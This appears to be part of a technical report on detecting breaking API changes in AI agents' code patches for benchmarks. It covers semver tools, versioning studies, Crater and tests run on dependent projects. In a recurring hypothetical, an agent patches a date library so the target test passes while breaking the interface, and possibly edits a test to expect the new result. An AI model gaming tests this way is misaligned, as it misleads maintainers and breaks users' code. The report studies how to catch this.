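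cargo-semver-checks had 30 lints at the end of 2022 and 242 at the end of 2025. *Continue resolving cargo-semver-checks blockers for merging into cargo*, one of the Rust Project's goals for 2026, lists 245. The plan is for cargo to run the checks by default whenever a maintainer publishes a crate, with an option to override them, but two problems have to be solved first.

Most of the breaks that cargo-semver-checks still misses occur because it can't reliably compare types. If a function's parameter changes from `i64`, a whole number, to `String`, almost every call fails to compile, but the tool doesn't report it. It can't report every change of type, because some are compatible. A change from `impl Display` (any type that the program can display as text) to `String`, or the reverse, breaks only some uses. The Rust Project therefore plans to generate a witness program whenever a type might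 have changed, and compile it to check whether the change is breaking. A contributor built the basis for this in 2025.

Most of the remaining false alarms come from items that one crate re-exports from another. Suppose maintainers move a type into a second crate and re-export it from the first under its old name. Users' code still works, but rustdoc produces a separate file for each crate and the tool can't yet reliably connect them, so the type can look missing.

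False alarms used to come mainly from items that maintainers had deliberately hidden from the documentation. For their 2023 survey of Rust releases, Nowak and Gruevski discarded about 10,000 reports as wrong or inconclusive, and more than 6,000 of these were about such items. The developers now treat every false alarm as a bug. They also run all the lints on pairs of identical versions, where any report must be wrong, and this has prevented around a dozen subtle bugs. Anyone who adds an interface comparison to a benchmark could easily run the same test.

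### Why Python is harder

Most of the agent benchmarks discussed so far use Python projects, and Python makes nearly every step of the comparison harder. The language has no standard way to declare what is public, according to Griffe's documentation page *Public APIs*. Developers instead use several conventions, which can conflict. They can start private names with an underscore, and they can list a module's public names in a variable called `__all__`. PEP 8, Python's official style guide, treats documented interfaces as public and undocumented ones as internal, according to the forum post *Python API exposure mechanisms (public/internal)*. An undocumented function with no leading underscore is therefore public under the underscore convention but internal under PEP 8.

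Imports add to the confusion. Suppose that the date library has these two files:

```python
# dates/_core.py
def parse(text, tz=None):
    ...

# dates/__init__.py
from datetime import date
from dates._core import parse
```

Users can now write both `dates.date` and `dates.parse`, and neither name starts with an underscore. The maintainers want to offer only `parse`, which they define in a private file and re-export, as is common in Python packages. `date` is available only because the library imported it for its own use.

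If an agent deletes the unused import of `date`, a tool that treats every name without an underscore as public will report a break. A tool that ignores all imported names avoids this false alarm but also misses the removal of the `parse` import, which breaks every user's code. The Scientific Python developer guide recommends `__all__` as the solution. Here, `__all__ = ["parse"]` would make the maintainers' intention clear, but a benchmark has to work with the conventions its projects already use.

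Python also makes more of a function's declaration part of its interface than Java does. Java callers pass arguments by position, so parameter names don't matter to them, and compiled Java code can omit the names. Python callers can usually pass arguments by position or name, so changing either the order or the names of the parameters can break their code. Callers who leave out an argument also depend on its default value.

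Python declarations often omit types. `def parse(text, tz=None)` doesn't specify which types the function accepts or returns. A tool can compare return types only if the developers added them or the tool can infer them from the code.

*Bridge* (2026) gives some indication of how much these differences matter. Its tool finds cases where dependent projects updated their calls after a library changed. It found 305 of 344 such cases in Java (88.7%) but only 155 of 242 in Python (64.0%), with precision slightly above 90% in both. Python's figure was lower mainly because the tool had difficulty resolving function signatures and recognising deprecation, the practice of warning users before removing something. Detecting breaking changes is a different task, but it also depends on resolving signatures correctly.

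### AexPy and Griffe

Du and Ma of Nanjing University developed AexPy, a research tool for finding breaking changes in Python packages, and published it in 2022. AexPy imports the package and examines the resulting objects, so it can find functions that the package creates or renames during import. It also uses mypy, a Python type checker, to add type information. It then matches two versions of the package and grades each change by severity. The *aexpy* entry on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, reproduces the tool's documentation.

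According to Chen and colleagues, AexPy found 86.9% of known breaking changes, and 93.5% of its reports were correct. Those figures would give an F1 of about 0.90, which isn't directly comparable with Roseau's 0.99 because the two tools were evaluated on different cases. AexPy found a much larger share of breaking changes than one JavaScript tool in the same review, which inferred types from running code and found only 14 of 176.

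AexPy needs a package's dependencies because importing the package runs some of its code, but a benchmark's containers already include them. Maintenance may be the bigger obstacle, since the developers hadn't changed the tool's code for almost two years when Ecosyste.ms compiled its entry on AexPy.

Griffe is a more practical option for comparing a Python project before and after a patch. It can compare any two commits in the project's history, and the main command is short:

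```
griffe check dates --against 2.4.1
```

Griffe's *Checking APIs* lists the changes it reports. For functions, these include removing or reordering parameters, adding a required parameter, making an optional one required, changing a default value, and changing whether callers may pass an argument by position or name. Griffe also reports public objects that disappear or become a different kind of object, changed values of public attributes, and classes that lose a parent class. It has no separate category for renamed parameters, so it would describe the change in the date library as a removal:

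```
dates.parse(tz): Parameter was removed
```

There don't seem to be any published precision or recall figures for Griffe, but its documentation recommends a practice that is likely to cause false alarms. To change a default value gradually, developers first replace it with a special marker, which lets the function detect that the caller omitted the argument. The function then behaves as before and warns that the default will change. When Griffe's developers compared two versions of their own code, one reported change was a default going from `True` to `_sentinel`, the documentation's name for this marker. An agent that follows this advice to protect users could therefore get a worse result than one that leaves the default alone.

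### Six edits

The tools' documented rules lead to the following results for six common edits:

| Edit | Whom it breaks | Griffe (Python) | Roseau (Java) | cargo-semver-checks (Rust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a function | Everyone who uses it | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Rename a parameter | Python callers who pass it by name | Reported as a removal | Not reported | Not reported |
| Add a required parameter | Every caller | Reported | Reported as a removal | Reported |
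| Add an optional parameter at the end | Usually nobody | Not reported | Not reported | Not possible in Rust |
| Add a variant to an enumeration | Code that must cover every variant | Not reported | Not reported | Reported, unless marked non-exhaustive |
| Return None where the function raised an error | Callers who handle the error | Not reported | Reported only if the method's declaration changes | Probably not reported |

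Removing a function is the simplest case, if the tool can determine that the function is public. Adding a required parameter is almost as clear. Roseau reports this change as a removal because it identifies a Java method partly by its parameter types, and the method with the old parameter types no longer exists.

Whether renaming a parameter is a break depends on the language. In Java and Rust, the two tools are right not to report it. In Python, Griffe can't determine whether any callers use the name. Developers who want to be free to rename a parameter can put a slash after it in the declaration, which makes it positional-only, so no caller can pass it by name.

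Adding an optional parameter is normally safe only at the end of the parameter list. If the agent changes `parse(text, tz=None)` to `parse(text, strict=False, tz=None)`, the call `parse(field, "UTC")` passes "UTC" as the value of `strict`. Griffe would report that `tz` has moved. Adding a parameter to a method can also break subclasses that override it, because an override that doesn't accept the new argument will fail if the library starts passing it. Griffe wouldn't report this problem.

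Java has no default values for parameters, so developers usually get the same effect by adding an overload. Roseau treats the addition as compatible because the new method isn't abstract. But as in the earlier `foo` example, a new overload can silently redirect existing calls when callers recompile.

The effect of adding a variant to an enumeration also depends on the language. Rust's compiler normally requires a `match` to cover every variant, and Java's does the same for some uses of enumerations, so a new variant can stop a dependent project from compiling. Roseau's rules nevertheless treat a new variant in Java as an ordinary addition. Python doesn't check for missing cases, so a program that handles three order statuses with a chain of `if` statements will keep running when the library adds a fourth, but may handle it incorrectly.

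The last edit puts missing dates into project two's data. It doesn't change the declaration of `parse`, and Griffe doesn't check which errors a function raises. If the library's developers had declared that `parse` returns a `date`, the agent might have changed this to `date | None`. A tool that compares return types could report that change, but Griffe doesn't compare them yet.

Java and Rust record more information about errors. A Java method must declare one category of errors it can raise, called checked exceptions. If the agent removed such a declaration, code that handles the error might no longer compile, and Roseau has a rule for this. In Rust, an error that callers are expected to handle is part of the return type, so if the agent changed it, the compiler would reject most of the affected code. cargo-semver-checks would probably miss the change because it can't yet compare types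 properly.

### Changes that leave the signature alone

Comparing signatures generally can't detect behavioural breaks, and Roseau doesn't read method bodies. If the agent had introduced an error into `parse` while correcting the week calculation, so that dates in December were a day late, none of these tools would report it. In their review, Chen and colleagues found no approach that reliably detects behavioural changes when types stay the same.

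Default values are a partial exception. In Python, they are written in the function's declaration, so Griffe can report a change like the one to scikit-learn's `gamma`. But if a function declares `gamma=None` and chooses the actual value in its body, Griffe can't detect a change to that value. Detecting these changes is useful because they can affect many projects. In a study by Montandon and colleagues, cited in *Who Broke Me?* (2026), changed defaults affected 35% of the scikit-learn users analysed.

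Some tools also analyse function bodies. *Who Broke Me?* describes Sembid, which compares the structure of functions whose signatures haven't changed, and UnCheckGuard, which lists newly added errors that Java methods don't have to declare. Chen and colleagues report that UnCheckGuard's evaluation found such errors in 120 of 302 libraries. Uppdatera reports which changed functions a given project can reach through its calls.

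These tools check more than signatures, but they are hard to apply to an agent's patch. Uppdatera would report that `parse` changed and that both dependent projects call it, but it would report the same for the reference patch, which has to change `parse` to correct the week calculation. UnCheckGuard looks for errors that a library adds, while the agent's patch removes one.

Interface comparison can also report breaks that don't affect anyone. Its rules cover changes that could make some program fail, but many parts of an interface have few or no users. *BreakGuard* (2026) notes that the reports are often noisy for an individual project, which uses only a few of a library's methods. In one group of Java libraries that Chen and colleagues discuss, the median library broke compatibility in 14.8% of its interface changes, but the median share of client projects affected was only 2.5%. Part of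 this gap arises because many projects don't install new versions, so the gap doesn't prove that the remaining breaks are harmless.

Changes to a library's own tests can be a better clue to behavioural breaks than its signatures. Of the 296 behavioural breaks in Java libraries mentioned earlier, 267 (90.2%) came with changes to the library's tests, while the maintainers documented only 82. If an agent working on the date library edited `test_bad_input` to expect None, a reviewer could find the edit by looking for old tests whose expected results had changed. An agent that never ran that test would leave no such evidence.

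## Semantic versioning as a rule for which breaks are allowed

An interface comparison lists the differences between releases, and semantic versioning gives a rule for whether those differences are allowed. Under this rule, maintainers can remove a function if they call the next release 3.0.0, but not if they call it 2.4.2.

Package managers, the programs that download libraries, use version numbers to select which releases to install. Under npm's default setting, a project that specifies version 2.4.1 of a library can also receive later releases below 3.0.0, as Venturini, Cogo and colleagues explain in *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023). A breaking change in 2.4.2 can therefore reach projects whose developers never decided to upgrade, while one in 3.0.0 affects a project only after its developers choose to move to that version.

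### From a list of changes to a version number

The rules in *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* amount to a procedure for finding the lowest version number that permits a set of changes. For a library at 1.0.0 or later, it has four steps:

1. Cross out every change to code outside the declared public interface.
2. If any remaining change is incompatible with existing uses, the next release must be a major one.
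3. If none is, but the patch adds public functionality or marks some as deprecated, the next release must be at least a minor one.
4. Otherwise, a patch release is enough.

The most serious change decides the result, however many harmless ones accompany it. For the date library at version 2.4.1, the procedure gives these answers:

| Change | Lowest permitted version |
|---|---|
| Correct the week calculation | 2.4.2 |
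| Rename a function in the private file `_core.py` that users can't reach any other way | 2.4.2 |
| Add an optional parameter at the end of `parse` | 2.5.0 |
| Add `timezone`, keep `tz` working and mark it as deprecated | 2.5.0 |
| Rename `tz` to `timezone` | 3.0.0 |
| Return None where `parse` raised a ValueError | 3.0.0 |

The agent's patch corrects the week calculation but also makes the last two changes, so the maintainers could release it only as 3.0.0. The agent could have introduced the clearer name without a break:

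```python
def parse(text, timezone=None, tz=None):
    """Return the date in text. Raise ValueError on bad input."""
    if tz is not None:
        warnings.warn("tz is deprecated, use timezone", DeprecationWarning)
        timezone = tz
    ...
```

Calls that use `tz="UTC"` or pass the zone by position still work. The specification recommends at least one minor release with a deprecation warning before a major release removes the old name. Griffe would still report that `tz` has moved, so someone has to check its list of differences before applying the procedure to it.

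Step 2 is hardest to apply to behaviour. Correcting the week calculation changes what `parse` returns, and a project that had been adding seven days to compensate will get dates a week late. The correction still counts as a patch-level change, because the specification defines a bug fix as an internal change that corrects wrong behaviour. Which behaviour counts as wrong often depends on the documentation. The docstring of `parse` says that bad input raises a ValueError, so returning None contradicts the documentation. Even for a bug fix, the specification suggests considering a major release if restoring the intended behaviour would drastically affect many users.

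A confirmed break proves that 2.4.2 is too low a version number. The number may still be too low when the list of breaks is empty, because the comparison tools miss most behavioural breaks.

### Exemptions

The broadest exemption covers versions below 1.0.0, where the specification allows any change at any time. For example, scikit-learn changed the default for `gamma` between versions 0.21 and 0.22, which the rules allowed. The specification advises that software used in production should probably already be at 1.0.0, but many maintainers don't follow this advice. In Hassnain's *CratesBump* (2026), a dataset of about two million pairs of consecutive Rust releases, 82.3% of the pairs were below 1.0.0.

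Cargo, Rust's package manager, uses a stricter rule, under which a release may break users only if it changes the leftmost nonzero number. An update from 0.4.5 to 0.5.0 is allowed to break users, but one from 0.4.5 to 0.4.6 is not. Below 0.1.0, every release is allowed to. This rule protects most users. Hassnain examined 569,997 releases like the update from 0.4.5 to 0.5.0 and found that only 2.2% of the dependency links to those packages would have accepted the new version automatically.

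Maintainers also exempt parts of a library that they label as experimental or internal, as Google did with `@Beta` in Guava. Ochoa and colleagues searched the 1,000 most popular Java libraries for such labels and found 48 that matched their keywords, but no common standard. They also point out that the specification doesn't cover how these labels relate to version numbers. One reasonable reading is that a label helps declare a project's public interface, so step 1 removes the labelled code. Go avoids some of the ambiguity because other projects can't import a package marked as internal.

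The specification has no exemption for security fixes, but a fix may have to block something users rely on. JavaServlet's `changeSessionId()`, for example, was a security measure that broke some users' code in a minor release. Rust's explicit policy for the language, set out in the design proposal *RFC 1122*, lets a minor release break existing code to fix compiler bugs or soundness problems (flaws that let safe-looking code cause undefined behaviour). The policy doesn't cover libraries. A benchmark with security tasks would need a similar exception for breaks that the fix requires.

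For libraries, Rust's *RFC 1105* distinguishes breaking changes from major ones. To leave libraries room to grow, its authors allow a break in a minor release if users can repair it locally, in a way that they could also have written in advance. An example in Rust's *SemVer Compatibility*, the current guide for package authors, shows how this works:

```rust
// library: the patch adds a trait with a method foo
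pub trait NewTrait { fn foo(&self) {} }
impl NewTrait for i32 {}

// dependent project
use updated_crate::*;        // imports every public name
pub trait LocalTrait { fn foo(&self) {} }
impl LocalTrait for i32 {}

fn main() {
    123i32.foo();            // no longer compiles: which foo?
}
```

Adding the trait is a minor change because the project could have written `LocalTrait::foo(&123i32)` from the start, and that call compiles with both versions of the library. Renaming a public function is a major change because no call written in advance would work with both names. Changing documented behaviour is also a major change, but Rust's policy allows undocumented behaviour to change in a minor release.

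This policy changes step 2 of the decision procedure from "any incompatible change" to "any incompatible change that the language's conventions classify as major". A benchmark would need a separate list of these changes for each language.

### How often maintainers break the rules

Ochoa and colleagues ran the largest study of Java releases discussed here. They repeated an older study by Raemaekers and colleagues, which had found breaks in about 30% of releases on Maven Central, the main collection of Java libraries. The new study compared 119,879 pairs of adjacent releases from 2005 to 2018, using a tool built on japicmp. It excluded pre-releases, libraries that no outside project used, and breaks in code labelled as unstable, and it counted only binary compatibility breaks.

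Two of its headline results can seem to conflict: 83.4% of upgrades followed semantic versioning, yet 20.1% of non-major releases broke something. The counts show how they fit together:

| Kind of upgrade | Total | With a break | Counted as compliant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major | 2,431 | 1,503 | 2,431 |
| Below 1.0.0 | 18,857 | 5,036 | 18,857 |
| Minor | 23,309 | 8,837 | 14,472 |
| Patch | 75,282 | 11,031 | 64,251 |
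| All | 119,879 | 26,407 | 100,011 |

The 83.4% is the 100,011 upgrades that followed the rules, out of 119,879. It includes every major release and every release below 1.0.0, since the rules allow those to break anything. The 20.1% is the 19,868 minor and patch releases with a break, out of the 98,591 that should have had none. The second figure is the better measure of how well maintainers keep their promises, because the first would rise if more libraries stayed below 1.0.0.

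Compliance improved over time. Of the minor and patch releases published in 2005, 67.7% contained a break, compared with 16.0% in 2018.

Go shows the same pattern with a larger gap. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined 124,532 library versions and found that 86.3% complied with semantic versioning, although 28.6% of minor and patch releases contained a break. Half of the upgrades were below 1.0.0 and so complied automatically. Some of the breaks are doubtful, because the study counted any change to the value of a public constant as a break. A library that stores its own version number in such a constant would register a break at every release.

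The survey of Rust releases by Nowak and Gruevski found far fewer violations. They ran cargo-semver-checks on 14,389 minor and patch releases published since 2017 from the 1,000 most downloaded packages, and found violations in 464 releases (3.2%) and 172 packages (17.2%). They counted a violation only if they could write a witness program for it. Several of the affected maintainers confirmed all the findings they were asked about. Most hadn't known about the violations, but a few had made the break on purpose, for example to withdraw something they had accidentally made public one release earlier.

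Many of the Rust violations came from adding something. New enum variants affected 138 of the 464 releases, and new fields in structs that users could construct affected 123. Missing methods were the most common violation by individual count, with 791 cases, but they occurred in only 41 releases.

In November 2026, Hassnain found a higher rate in a random sample of packages than the earlier survey had found in the most popular ones. The tool could check 204 minor and patch releases, each from a different package, and flagged 31. Hassnain read the code behind every flag and confirmed 24 as real breaks. These were 14.9% of the minor releases and 8.7% of the patch releases, under Cargo's reading of version numbers. The tool's newer rules explain little of the difference between the surveys, because the rates only fall to 12.9% and 6.8% with the rules available in mid-2023. The more likely causes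 are the choice of packages and the earlier survey's stricter standard of proof, but Hassnain didn't test them separately.

| Study | Minor and patch releases checked | Share with a break |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ochoa and colleagues, Java | 98,591 | 20.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Go | 59,527 | 28.6% |
| Nowak and Gruevski, popular Rust packages | 14,389 | 3.2% |
| Hassnain, random Rust packages | 204 | 11.8% |

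All four studies compared names and declarations, so they missed nearly all behavioural breaks. According to Hassnain, the Java tool Sembid found two to four times as many functions and classes with behavioural breaks as with changed signatures. The true rates could therefore be much higher.

The table has no row for Python, the language of most of the agent benchmarks discussed so far. The violation rates collected in Chen and colleagues' review come from Java and JavaScript. Python has no standard way to declare what is public, which would make a violation rate for Python hard to measure and interpret.

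### How many users the breaks reach

Ochoa and colleagues also estimated how many dependent projects would stop working if they moved to the next release. They identified 293,817 projects that used one of the libraries and randomly sampled 15,701. Of these, 1,237 (7.9%) used the changed code in ways that would fail. In separate samples for each kind of release, the share was 5.0% for patch releases, 7.8% for minor releases, 11.7% for major releases and 16.8% for releases below 1.0.0. The version number is therefore related to the risk of breakage, even though maintainers often violate the rules.

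In Go, Li and colleagues found that dependent projects used only 3.1% of the broken items, but that 33.3% of the projects might be affected, because a few broken items had very many users. The 33.3% is much higher than the 7.9% for Java mainly because the Go study considered only projects whose library had a break in its next minor or patch release, whereas the Java study included projects whose next release broke nothing. About 6% of the Java projects facing a minor or patch release would fail, and about a fifth of those releases contained a break. If projects were spread evenly over the releases, roughly 30% of those facing a breaking release would fail, close to the Go figure.

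Venturini and colleagues used dependent projects' own tests, so they could also detect behavioural breaks. Of 384 randomly selected npm packages, 11.7% had failed at some point because of a change in a library they used, directly or indirectly. About 44% of these breaks came in minor releases and another 44% in patch releases.

### Comparing agents with maintainers

In these studies, the human baseline for breaking interfaces is well above zero, so a benchmark that expected agents never to break one would hold them to a stricter standard than experienced maintainers meet.

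However, the baseline is per release, and a release usually contains many patches. Suppose each release combines ten patches, each with the same independent chance *p* of breaking something. A release then contains a break with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which equals 20.1% when *p* is about 2.2%. Under these assumptions, an agent that broke the interface in 10% of its patches would do so more than four times as often as Java maintainers, even though 10% is lower than 20.1%. The number ten is invented, and real patches vary enormously, so the studies can't provide an exact target for agents. Running the same comparison on the reference patches would give a fairer baseline, because those are single changes made for the same tasks.

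The low number of affected users may not hold for agents either. Ochoa and colleagues suspect that maintainers tend to make breaking changes in parts of a library that few people use. Maintainers can learn which parts those are from years of bug reports and complaints. An agent that sees only the repository and one issue may not know this, and could rename a popular parameter as readily as an obscure one. The same number of breaks would then affect more users. The studies of maintainers don't show whether this happens, but running the tests of dependent projects could provide evidence.

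### A permitted level for each task

A benchmark could apply semantic versioning by assigning each task the highest level of change it justifies and flagging any solution that requires a higher one. In the date library, correcting week notation would be a "patch" task, adding month names in other languages would be "minor" because it needs new functionality, and ending support for two-digit years would be "major". The agent's change for the first task requires a major release, so the benchmark would flag it even though the target test passes.

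The rule needs some tolerance for bug fixes. Rust's guide notes that a bug fix may need a small compatible change to the interface, which would technically require a minor release. An agent might also add a helper function and forget the leading underscore that marks it as private. That adds to the public interface and could burden the maintainers later, but it doesn't break existing calls. A benchmark concerned with breakage could record such additions as warnings and fail only patches that require a major release.

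The rule is too generous for tasks at the major level. For example, dropping support for two-digit years justifies a major release, but it doesn't justify renaming `tz` in the same patch. These tasks need to specify which parts of the interface may change.

The level has to be assigned because a commit between two releases has no version number. After releasing 2.4.1, the maintainers may merge forty patches before they choose the next number, which depends on the most serious change. Merging a breaking patch does not by itself violate semantic versioning, because the maintainers can still call the next release 3.0.0 or undo the break before releasing it. Once they publish a version, the specification forbids them to alter it, so they have to correct any mistake in a new release.

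A benchmark can get around this by treating each patch as a separate release and asking whether the maintainers could publish it at the version level the task permits. This is stricter than real practice when a project is already preparing a major release, because its maintainers might welcome a break.

The project's history can help set the level. If the reference patch first appeared in version 2.4.2, the maintainers evidently considered it suitable for a patch release. If it first appeared in 3.0.0, the version number is little help, because another change may have prompted the major release. Predicting the level statistically works poorly. Hassnain trained seven models to predict the kind of release from 41 features, such as the number of functions changed and the time elapsed. The best model reached an average F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.24 for always guessing "minor", and it did worst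 on patch releases. Reading the issue and applying the specification's definitions is slower, but it gives a level that someone can check and dispute.

Under a literal reading of the specification, an agent working on a project below 1.0.0, such as scikit-learn 0.21, could break anything without penalty. Cargo's rule is a better model for a benchmark because it allows breaking changes in 0.22.0 but not in a bug-fix release such as 0.21.1. Some projects use dates as version numbers, which don't indicate compatibility. For those projects, a benchmark would have to use the project's written policy or apply the permitted level as its own standard.

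## Running the tests of projects that depend on the code

Maintainers can also test a change by running the tests of projects that use the library, first with the old code and then with the new. A test that passes with the old code and fails with the new is evidence of a break. Unlike comparing interfaces or applying version rules, this method doesn't require deciding in advance what could break a user's code, and it can also find behavioural breaks.

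### How Crater tests changes to Rust

The Rust Project does this with a tool called Crater, mainly to test changes to the Rust compiler, which every Rust program depends on. Crater compiles and tests every crate on crates.io, Rust's public package collection, along with a few projects from GitHub, according to the *Crater* page in the Rust Project's guide for compiler developers.

Crater runs the same command on each crate twice, once with an old version of the compiler and once with a new one. If the crate passes with the old version and fails with the new one, Crater reports a regression. A crate that fails both times was already broken, so it provides no evidence about the change.

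The two runs should differ only in the compiler, but a new version of a dependency released between them could cause a failure that looked like the compiler's fault. According to the Cargo team's *Crater*, the tool therefore creates a lockfile to fix the exact version of every dependency, downloads everything in advance, and then runs the crates without network access.

Developers can have Crater check that the crates compile, build them fully, or build them and run their tests. The compiler guide gives about 3 to 4 days for a check and 5 to 6 days for the other two, but actual runs can be faster. The run records Crater's *beta-1.95-4* (2026) and Crater's *beta-1.96-1* (2026) give slightly under two days for a check and about two and a third days for a test run. Each run also waited more than a day to start.

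Someone then has to read the results. The Rust Project's *Triaging Crater Runs* advises that compiler failures are usually genuine, while test failures are mostly spurious. The release team groups the genuine failures by cause and opens one issue per group, because a single change can break thousands of crates.

Rust 1.80, released in 2024, broke projects that used older versions of the date library `time`. Those versions left a type for the compiler to infer, which worked only while there was one candidate. When Rust's standard library added a second, they stopped compiling. According to DevClass' *Rust 1.80.0 breaks existing code such as time crate*, one contributor put the number of regressions at 5,400. Test results had shown how widespread the breakage would be, but the library team still had to judge whether it was acceptable. The team discussed the problem before the release and decided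 that the affected projects should update `time`.

The age of the affected code can influence such decisions. According to notes from a language-team meeting, members of the Rust Project considered a change that broke crates six to nine years old. One member pointed out that this was still a breaking change. Another noted that GitHub repositories, which may contain code that nobody will ever touch again, accounted for much more of the breakage than published crates did.

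A Crater run with no regressions doesn't prove that a change is safe, because Crater can't test companies' private code and runs only on Linux with one type of processor. Many crates also don't build in its environment, need network access or have flaky tests.

Crater is feasible because nearly all Rust projects use the same two commands, `cargo build` and `cargo test`. alexwlchan's *My randline project is tested by Crater* argues that such a tool would be impossible in a language like Python, where every project runs its tests differently. That is probably true for a tool that has to test every package automatically. But a benchmark needs only a few dozen dependent projects for each library, so someone can work out each project's commands once and save them in a container, as was done for SWE-bench's tasks.

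### From a compiler to one library

The same method works for a single library, with the patched library taking the place of the new compiler:

1. Choose dependent projects and fix each one at a particular commit.
2. Record the exact version of everything the project installs.
3. Run the project's tests several times with the unpatched library, and discard any test that fails.
4. Replace the library with the patched copy, change nothing else and run the remaining tests again.
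5. Rerun each new failure with both copies. Keep it only if the test consistently passes with the old copy and fails with the patched one.

For a project that uses the date library, steps 2 to 4 could look like this:

```
pip install -r requirements.lock                     # includes dates 2.4.1
pytest                                               # baseline
pip install --force-reinstall --no-deps ./patched    # still numbered 2.4.1
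pytest
```

The `--no-deps` option prevents the installer from also updating other packages. The patched copy keeps the old version number because a new number could itself cause failures.

Creating a reliable set of such projects takes a lot of screening. *BUMP* (2024), a dataset of Java projects that broke when a dependency changed, started with 5,364 candidate updates and ended up with 571 reproducible ones from 153 projects. Each update comes as two containers, one with the old version of the dependency and one with the new.

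In a 2024 experiment, the Rust Project planned to save time by running Crater on three compiler changes together and then rerunning only the failing crates for each change separately. This would be harder with agents' patches, because patches for the same task usually edit the same lines and can't be combined.

### Which dependent projects to run

In *Using Others' Tests to Identify Breaking Updates*, Mujahid, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2020) tried the method on JavaScript packages from npm. To find versions that had caused problems, they looked for commits that only returned a dependency to an older version. They randomly chose ten of these cases, from popular packages such as Express and jQuery, and ran other projects' tests with the older and newer versions.

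To keep the comparison fair, they built a proxy that made npm look as it had on the date of each project's commit. Even so, most of the dependent projects turned out to be unusable:

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---:|
| Used the older version of the library | 5,853 |
| Had a test script | 3,473 |
| Mujahid and colleagues tried to build | 1,447 |
| Built successfully | 904 |
| Passed their tests with the older version | 314 |

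Builds failed most often because the project's own dependencies wouldn't install (about 41% of failures). Only 22% of the projects for which a build was attempted could provide evidence about the newer version.

The method caught six of the ten bad versions. Judging from the percentages, only one to three projects failed for each of these six, 13 of 245 in total (5.3%). A benchmark that runs only a few dependents could easily miss a break. If a break makes a random 5% of usable projects fail, ten projects have a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% chance of including at least one that fails, and fifty have a 92% chance. At a 22% success rate, finding fifty usable projects would mean trying about 230. Because there are so few real failures, a single flaky test could also decide the result, which is why step 5 is important.

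The four misses had different causes:

- **ESLint:** Developers mostly use this code checker while writing software, but Mujahid and colleagues selected projects that needed it in production. Only two usable projects remained.
- **Intl.js:** Its users are mainly websites, which developers rarely publish on npm. Four usable projects remained.
- **jQuery:** It runs in web browsers, and the dependents' tests didn't exercise it at all.
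- **Nodemon:** The new version failed only in older JavaScript environments, and the experiment used a recent one.

All ten versions were known to have caused trouble, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm about a harmless version.

Mujahid and colleagues put projects with the highest test coverage first. Coverage here means the share of a project's own code that its tests run, so a project could score highly without testing the library much. The tool in *Automatically Assessing and Extending Code Coverage for NPM Packages* (2021) sorts compatible dependents by downloads and then measures whether their tests run the library's code. A benchmark could look more narrowly for tests that run the functions near the expected patch.

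Adding more projects eventually stops helping if they all use the same features. For most of the ten libraries, the share of library code that the dependents' tests reached levelled off after about 20 projects. The highest share for any library was 55%. Choosing projects that use the library in different ways is probably more likely to catch a breaking change than choosing the most popular ones.

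### What the dependents' tests miss

Tests can also run a changed library function without detecting the change. Developers write tests mainly to check their own project's logic, so most tests use libraries only indirectly. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which updating the dependencies of 8,086 Java packages to their latest versions caused test failures in only 2.3% of cases. Ochoa and colleagues looked at how projects used the changed code and estimated that 7.9% would fail on moving to a library's next release. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but a low rate of test failures could mean either that few updates break anything or that the tests are weak.

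Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, separated these explanations by deliberately introducing faults. They first ran the tests of 521 well-tested Java projects and recorded which library calls the tests reached. For 262 projects, they then created 1,122,420 artificial updates, each with a small fault in a library function that the tests ran, such as a changed comparison or arithmetic operator. They also tried their tool Uppdatera, which reports which changed functions a project can reach.

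| Measure | Direct dependencies | Indirect dependencies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Library calls that a project's tests reach (median) | 58% | 20% |
| Planted faults that the tests detect (mean) | 47% | 35% |
| Planted faults that Uppdatera detects (mean) | 74% | 64% |

Even when the tests ran the faulty function, they detected less than half of the faults on average. Counting calls that no test reached as misses would lower the detection rate for direct dependencies to about 26% (55% average coverage × 47% average detection), a rough estimate because the two averages come from different sets of projects. Test quality also varies a lot, and a quarter of the projects detected at least 80% of the faults in their direct dependencies.

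Uppdatera's higher detection rate comes with more false alarms. On 22 real updates, four of which were unsafe, it flagged all four, while the projects' tests caught one. It also wrongly flagged six safe updates that the tests had correctly passed, mostly because it could not detect that a rewritten function still did the same thing. Tests are better at accepting harmless changes, which matters for a benchmark because agents often rewrite code while fixing it.

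A real change to the Java library Commons Text shows how a reasonable test can miss a break. In simplified form:

```java
// version 1.9: a separate list that can grow
return new ArrayList<>(Arrays.asList(tokens));
// version 1.10: a fixed-size view of the library's own data
return Arrays.asList(tokens);

// dependent project's test
List<String> fruits = Products.fetch("apple,banana");
assertEquals(2, fruits.size());
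```

The list has the right contents in both versions, so the test passes. If another part of the project adds a third fruit to the list, that code works with version 1.9 but crashes with version 1.10. Sorting the list can also change the library's internal data.

Some tests don't run the library. Developers often replace it with a mock that returns a prepared answer, to make tests faster or more predictable. Such a test will pass even if the agent breaks the real library.

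### Recording the values exchanged with the library

Monce and colleagues built Gilesi, a Java tool that uses dependents' tests but doesn't rely on what those tests check. For each call a test makes to the library's public interface, Gilesi records the method, the object it was called on, the arguments, and the returned value or error. The records from one test form a snapshot. When the library changes, Gilesi runs the test again and compares the two snapshots. Any difference in the order of the calls or in the values counts as a possible behavioural break.

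In the Commons Text example, the old snapshot contains an `ArrayList` holding "apple" and "banana", and the new one contains a different kind of list with the same contents. Gilesi would report this difference even though the test passes.

Simple values such as numbers and text are easy to store and compare, but libraries also return complex objects of their own. Gilesi gives each of these objects an identifier and records what its methods return when the project calls them. The reasoning is that a difference inside an object can't affect the project until the project uses that object.

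Monce and colleagues tested Gilesi on two Java libraries and 27 projects that use them. They first excluded projects with failing or flaky tests. Then they replaced the library methods that the tests reached, one at a time, with versions that only returned a default value such as zero or null.

| Library | Methods replaced | Detected by the projects' tests | Detected by Gilesi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
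| Commons Lang | 106 | 100 | 105 |
| jsoup | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Total | 158 | 141 (89%) | 151 (96%) |

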